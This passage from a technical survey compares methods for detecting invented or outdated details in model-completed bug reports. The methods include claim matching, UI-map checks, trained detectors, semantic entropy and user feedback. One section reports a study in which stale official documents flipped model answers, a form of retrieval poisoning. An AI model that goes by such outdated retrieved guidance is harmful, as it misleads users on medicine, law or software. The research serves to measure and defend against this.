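The list should keep the report's own words. A model that paraphrases might change "old laptop" to "new laptop" because that makes more sense, and the checker would then approve a claim that isn't in the report. HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), avoids this by copying claims word for word before it compares them with the source.

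Tracing is easier if the model cites its sources as it writes. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system for legal questions that attaches an identifier to each rule it cites. A program checks that every identifier appears in the eight passages the system retrieved, and the whole answer fails if any citation is invented.

This proves that the rule exists, but not that it supports the point. A separate tool therefore pairs each claim with a passage from the source and labels the claim supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. In the export report, the first check is like finding "old laptop" in the user's message, and the second is like reading the rest of the sentence.

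### When the source supports the detail but is out of date

A support test usually checks a claim against a document, but not whether the document is still right. The instructions for such a test in *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools and documents, count a rephrased statement as grounded even if another part of the document contradicts it. This rule is suitable for finding invented claims, but the "Background export" step would pass the test.

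*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) explains why more careful tracing wouldn't help. It tests agents that inherit short notes, each linked to the record it came from. If a newer record replaces that one, the link is still correct, because the note did come from the old record, so a checker also has to look up the current record. In the study's archive, a request for a note's source returns the original record with any replacement beneath it. If help sites linked old pages to their replacements, a checker could find the new advice about "Background export" from the old page.

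The age of a source is a poor substitute for this. *Chronofy* (2026) tested a score that falls as the evidence behind an answer ages. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 897 news questions, and 341 of its answers were confident but wrong. The score flagged 84 of these (24.6%), but it flagged about 29% of all the answers, so flagging the same number at random would probably have caught more of the confident errors. The test may have been unfavourable to the score, because all the passages were already relevant to the questions and their scores varied little.

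Looking for the specific change works better, although SkillGuard, which checks stored instructions against live sources, still missed 10 of 22 outdated skills.

A model that checks the details can also be misled by an outdated page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance on medicine, law, software or platform rules had reversed. Outdated documents flipped 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. With instructions to follow the document, these shares rose to 66% and 75%. Ranking recent documents higher reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points if the dates were accurate. A model that sees only an old help page may well confirm an outdated setting.

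### Comparing the steps with the program

Running the steps in a completed bug report can expose errors that can't be found in any document. For example, only 13 of the 139 reports that ImproBR repaired proved fully reproducible. Comparing the steps with a recorded map of the program, like the one BugScribe uses, is an easier first check because it doesn't require a working copy of the product.

Mahmud, Saha and colleagues built AstroBR to do this for Android apps (*Combining Language and App UI Analysis*, 2025). GPT-4 searches the map for a path that matches the steps in order. AstroBR marks a step as correct if it matches one action, ambiguous if it matches several, and a vocabulary mismatch if it matches none. If another action is needed to connect two steps, AstroBR adds it as a missing step.

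AstroBR labels problems with the steps in bug reports. In one report about a mileage tracker, the step "Change the phone setting" matched nothing in the app. The user also wrote "Navigate to the 'Service Intervals' screen" without mentioning that this requires opening the app's menu first. AstroBR labels the step for entering information about the next oil change as ambiguous because it took three separate actions. In a test on 21 reports from five apps, AstroBR's labels scored 25.2% higher than those of an earlier system, Euler.

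AstroBR checks steps that people wrote, and it has no label for a real action that isn't needed to reproduce the fault. Saha and colleagues added such a label for BugScribe, but they could apply it only because they had a correct sequence of steps for each fault. Someone checking a new report doesn't have that sequence, so they would miss an unnecessary tap on a real button.

A step that matches nothing in an app's map may still be valid. The maps in the BugScribe study covered only 52.6% of the apps' activities (roughly, their screens) on average. Each map also describes one version of an app. For the note-taking program, the false File menu path would match a map of version 5.

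A failed run does not prove that a detail is wrong, because the agent in the BugScribe study failed in 29.2% of attempts even when the reports were correct.

### A detector for errors in bug-report summaries

A model can also learn to find errors by comparing two texts. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (May 2026) trained detectors to predict whether a summary contains an error, which sections are affected (steps, actual behaviour or expected behaviour), and whether the error is an addition, a removal or a change in the order of the steps.

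The researchers first had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 Mozilla bug reports, telling it to invent nothing and to write "Not specified" where a section was missing. In this sample, 47.9% had missing information and 12.3% had fabricated content. The paper's abstract doesn't make clear what these are percentages of, but they seem to be shares of the summaries' parts, because they add up to about the 60% of parts that the researchers call incomplete or fabricated.

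To get enough examples for training, the researchers made artificial errors. They had Mistral-7B rewrite well-structured Mozilla reports as single paragraphs and kept about 7,700 that preserved the content well. Each paragraph served as the source and its structured report as the summary. A model then altered one section in each of 3,800 structured reports. It altered the steps most often, partly because the researchers expected models to make more mistakes there.

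The best of the four trained detectors, Ministral-3B, correctly judged whether a summary contained an error in 89.8% of cases. The best model that had only received instructions scored 68.3%. The table shows Ministral-3B's results in more detail. Precision is the share of its alarms that were right, and recall is the share of actual errors it found.

| What the detector had to identify | Precision | Recall |
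|---|---|---|
| Error in the steps | 93.5% | 85.1% |
| Error in the actual behaviour | 98.9% | 65.6% |
| Error in the expected behaviour | 100% | 67.5% |
| Added content | 100% | 95.4% |
| Removed content | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| Reordered steps | 96.3% | 88.8% |

The detector made 163 incorrect predictions in 1,354 test cases. More than half (86) involved content removed from the actual or expected behaviour. The most common cause, in 73 cases, was missing or implicit information that was hard to notice. Some false alarms came from harmless paraphrases.

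The 95.4% recall for added content doesn't carry over to checking completions. Anything in a summary that isn't in its source is suspect, but a completion is supposed to add what the source lacks. If the detector compared the completed export report with the user's two sentences, it would have reason to flag every step, whether true or false. The error rates from the 80 reports don't carry over either, because a model has more opportunity to leave things out when it shortens a text and more opportunity to invent them when it completes one.

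Even for summaries, detection may be less accurate in practice than in these tests. A model generated the test errors, which may be easier to find than errors that arise naturally. About half of the reports contained an error, and precision would fall if errors were rarer.

### An early detector for completed product listings

Language models can fill in missing attributes in product listings, such as colour or size. *Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-phase detector for Amazon. The first phase looks for the added value, or something similar, in the original listing. To keep costs down, the detector sends only values without a match to a language model, Claude 2, which decides whether the listing supports them.

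In one example, the brand "Lilly Pulitzer" passed the check immediately because it appeared in the product's name. A size of 12 by 10 inches appeared nowhere in the input, and the model confirmed that it was unsupported.

When the first phase looked for exact matches, it sent 7.4% of short values and 12.5% of longer free text to the model. The researchers report precision and recall only relative to undisclosed targets. On short values, exact matching alone beat the precision target by 5% and the recall target by 9%. On free text, it beat the recall target by 11%, but precision was only 23% of its target, and Claude 2 hardly improved the combined score.

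Some of the false alarms were about common-sense details. A model had recommended a sandal for walking, and the human annotators accepted this although the listing didn't mention walking. A completed bug report that begins with "Open the program" could cause a false alarm for the same reason.

The first phase can also let errors through. It would find "old laptop" in the export user's message, so the language model would never process the sentence showing that export had worked on that laptop.

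### Agreement between repeated answers

Some checks don't need a source. A model that is guessing may give a different answer when asked the same question again, so disagreement between repeated answers can be a warning sign. The wording will vary even when the answers agree, so these methods group the answers by meaning, which is called semantic clustering.

*HalluScan* (2026) describes one version, semantic entropy. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other. If cluster *k* contains a share *p*ₖ of the answers, the entropy is

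*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ.

Suppose a model completes the export report ten times and puts Export in the File menu six times, in the Share menu three times and on a toolbar once. With natural logarithms, *H* is about 0.90. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers differed and 0 if all ten agreed.

All ten completions might wrongly name the File menu because most of the training text described version 5, or because the model received the same outdated help page each time. Their entropy would then be low, which *HalluScan* treats as a sign that an answer is grounded in fact. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) notes that the original work on semantic entropy treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem.

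Many later studies have blurred that distinction. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination defined it as confident error, and argued that detection methods mostly measure uncertainty that models already express.

### Agreement on one wrong reading

In July 2026, Richter and Papadakis measured how often agreement between programs is misleading when a request is incomplete. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B write ten programs for each task, then clustered programs that gave the same outputs for the same test inputs. The tasks included short Python exercises from the MBPP set, in versions with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions.

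All ten programs behaved the same way and were wrong on 23 to 55% of these altered tasks, depending on the model and the type of defect, compared with 10 to 11% of tasks with the original descriptions. A program counted as wrong if it didn't do what the task's author wanted, even if the model's reading of the description was reasonable, and a model can misread a user's request in the same way.

Disagreement between a model's programs is still useful when it occurs, because unclear descriptions produced more of it on average. In a simulation, GPT-4.1 mini asked a question only if its programs disagreed, and another model answered as the user. This raised success on the ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%. But the model returned a wrong program without asking anything in 11% to 49.7% of cases, depending on the set of underspecified tasks.

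The questions could also miss the main problem. If two programs shared a basic misunderstanding and differed only in how they handled an unusual input, the question would be about that input. The model's programs all agreed on something wrong in 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks before any questions, and in 48.7% after the last one.

Rare interpretations take many samples to find. If another interpretation has a 26% chance of appearing in each sample, there is still about a 5% chance that ten samples will all miss it (0.74¹⁰). An interpretation that appears only 1% of the time takes about 300 samples to find with the same certainty. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of sampling 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about $1.30 for one sample per task, $13.04 for ten and $391 for 300. Even if all 300 programs for a task were identical, the model could have made the same wrong assumption in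 each one.

A stronger model may not solve this problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models get larger, errors that vary between samples become much less common, while errors that repeat stay about as common or increase. All four types of detector in the study struggled with the repeated errors. Adding a second model improved detection, since different models often repeat different errors.

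### When the models lack the same information

A second model is less help in finding wrong details if it lacks the same fact as the first. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, November 2026) examines documents that give familiar words a special meaning. For example, one distribution agreement uses "Trademarks" only for the names in an attached list. A model that sees a later clause without this definition may apply the clause to every trademark.

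In their main test, Wu and Xiao used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 multiple-choice questions without the definitions and got 229 wrong. It also answered each question ten more times. The majority vote was still wrong on 142 of the 229, and all ten answers repeated the original error on 93.

The 229 questions were the ones the model had answered wrongly at first, so 62% is the share of those errors that voting left uncorrected. It doesn't measure the error rate of voting on all 761 questions or how many correct answers voting would change to wrong ones.

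Wu and Xiao tested whether disagreement could warn of a wrong answer by measuring how often a wrong answer showed more disagreement than a correct one, counting ties as half. The rate was 61.6% on 456 of the questions, compared with 50% by chance, but only 55.7% for familiar words with a new meaning. On those words, the model's stated confidence did no better than chance, at 46.3%.

Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. DeepSeek missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors had been independent. The two models may have given different wrong answers, in which case comparing their answers would still have revealed a problem.

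Giving DeepSeek the source's definition raised its accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6%. Having it write a definition from its own knowledge raised accuracy only to 70.8%, because this corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct answers wrong. Source definitions helped less with real contracts, where they corrected 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 320 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. Models drafted the questions and answer keys. A review of selected questions found some defective ones, but removing them barely changed the results.

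### Corrections from the user

Some facts in a bug report, such as which of the user's laptops failed, do not appear in any source. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) measured how much a user's correction adds to what a model can find by rereading its answer.

They took 500 difficult requests, such as programming and mathematics problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model made four faulty versions of each answer by reversing a cause and effect, deleting an essential detail, swapping a name or inverting a condition. It also wrote feedback from an imaginary user. They then had a model improve each faulty answer, once with the feedback and once without.

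Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. Feedback raised the much smaller Qwen3-8B's rate by more than 30 percentage points. Less specific feedback also helped. In a smaller test, Gemini fixed 92.8% of the errors when told the problem but not the solution, and 89.7% when told only that something was wrong.

In another test, on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, Gemini's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less certain because a model judged whether each revision dealt with the complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's.

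Models often failed to recognise the improvement. For cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only with feedback, the researchers asked the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It preferred the corrected one in 54.6% of cases with artificial errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. A team that uses a model to approve changes to a bug report could therefore reject a version that the user has just corrected.

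The paper's title is too strong for the artificial errors, since Gemini fixed most of them without help. It fits private facts about the user better, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues largely excluded those by keeping only feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question, which was 47.9% of the feedback they found. A correction such as "No, it's the new laptop" would probably not have qualified, so the study may understate the value of asking users about their own case.

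The wording of the question may also matter. People can be overconfident about generated code that looks finished, and they may approve a polished bug report just as readily. A user can say yes to "Is this report correct?" without checking, but has to supply the fact to answer "On which laptop does export fail?"

### Comparing the methods

The following figures come from different tests, so they can't rank the methods. A dash means that there is no suitable figure to report.

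| Method | Errors found | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector for bug-report summaries | 95.4% of additions, 38.3% of removals | None among its "addition" labels; 16.9% of its "removal" labels | A model with 3 billion parameters |
| Word matching in product listings | Recall 9% above target for short values, 11% above for free text | Precision 5% above target for short values, 77% below for free text | 7.4% of short values and 12.5% of free text go to a language model |
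| Age of the evidence (*Chronofy*) | 84 of 341 confident errors | About 180 of the 556 other answers | – |
| Live sources (SkillGuard) | 12 of 22 outdated skills | None in 599 cases without an important change | – |
| Running the steps with an agent (Saha and colleagues) | – | 29.2% of attempts with correct reports failed | – |
| Ten repeated answers (Wu and Xiao) | Any disagreement would flag 136 of 229 errors | – | Ten extra answers per question |
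| Clustering ten programs (Richter and Papadakis) | No warning on 23 to 55% of altered MBPP tasks, all answered wrongly | – | $13.04 for 378 tasks, against $1.30 for one program each |
| User feedback (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | Gemini's fixes rose from 86.3% to 95.6% on artificial errors | – | – |

The *Chronofy* false alarms are an estimate from its published rates, and some of those 556 answers were wrong too, just not confidently so.

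The missing false-alarm figures matter most for the check that compares repeated answers. Flagging any disagreement would catch 59% of DeepSeek's errors, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how many correct answers the check would also flag, since flagging every answer would catch all the errors. A team can measure the false-alarm rate for its own reports by running the check on completions that developers have already confirmed.
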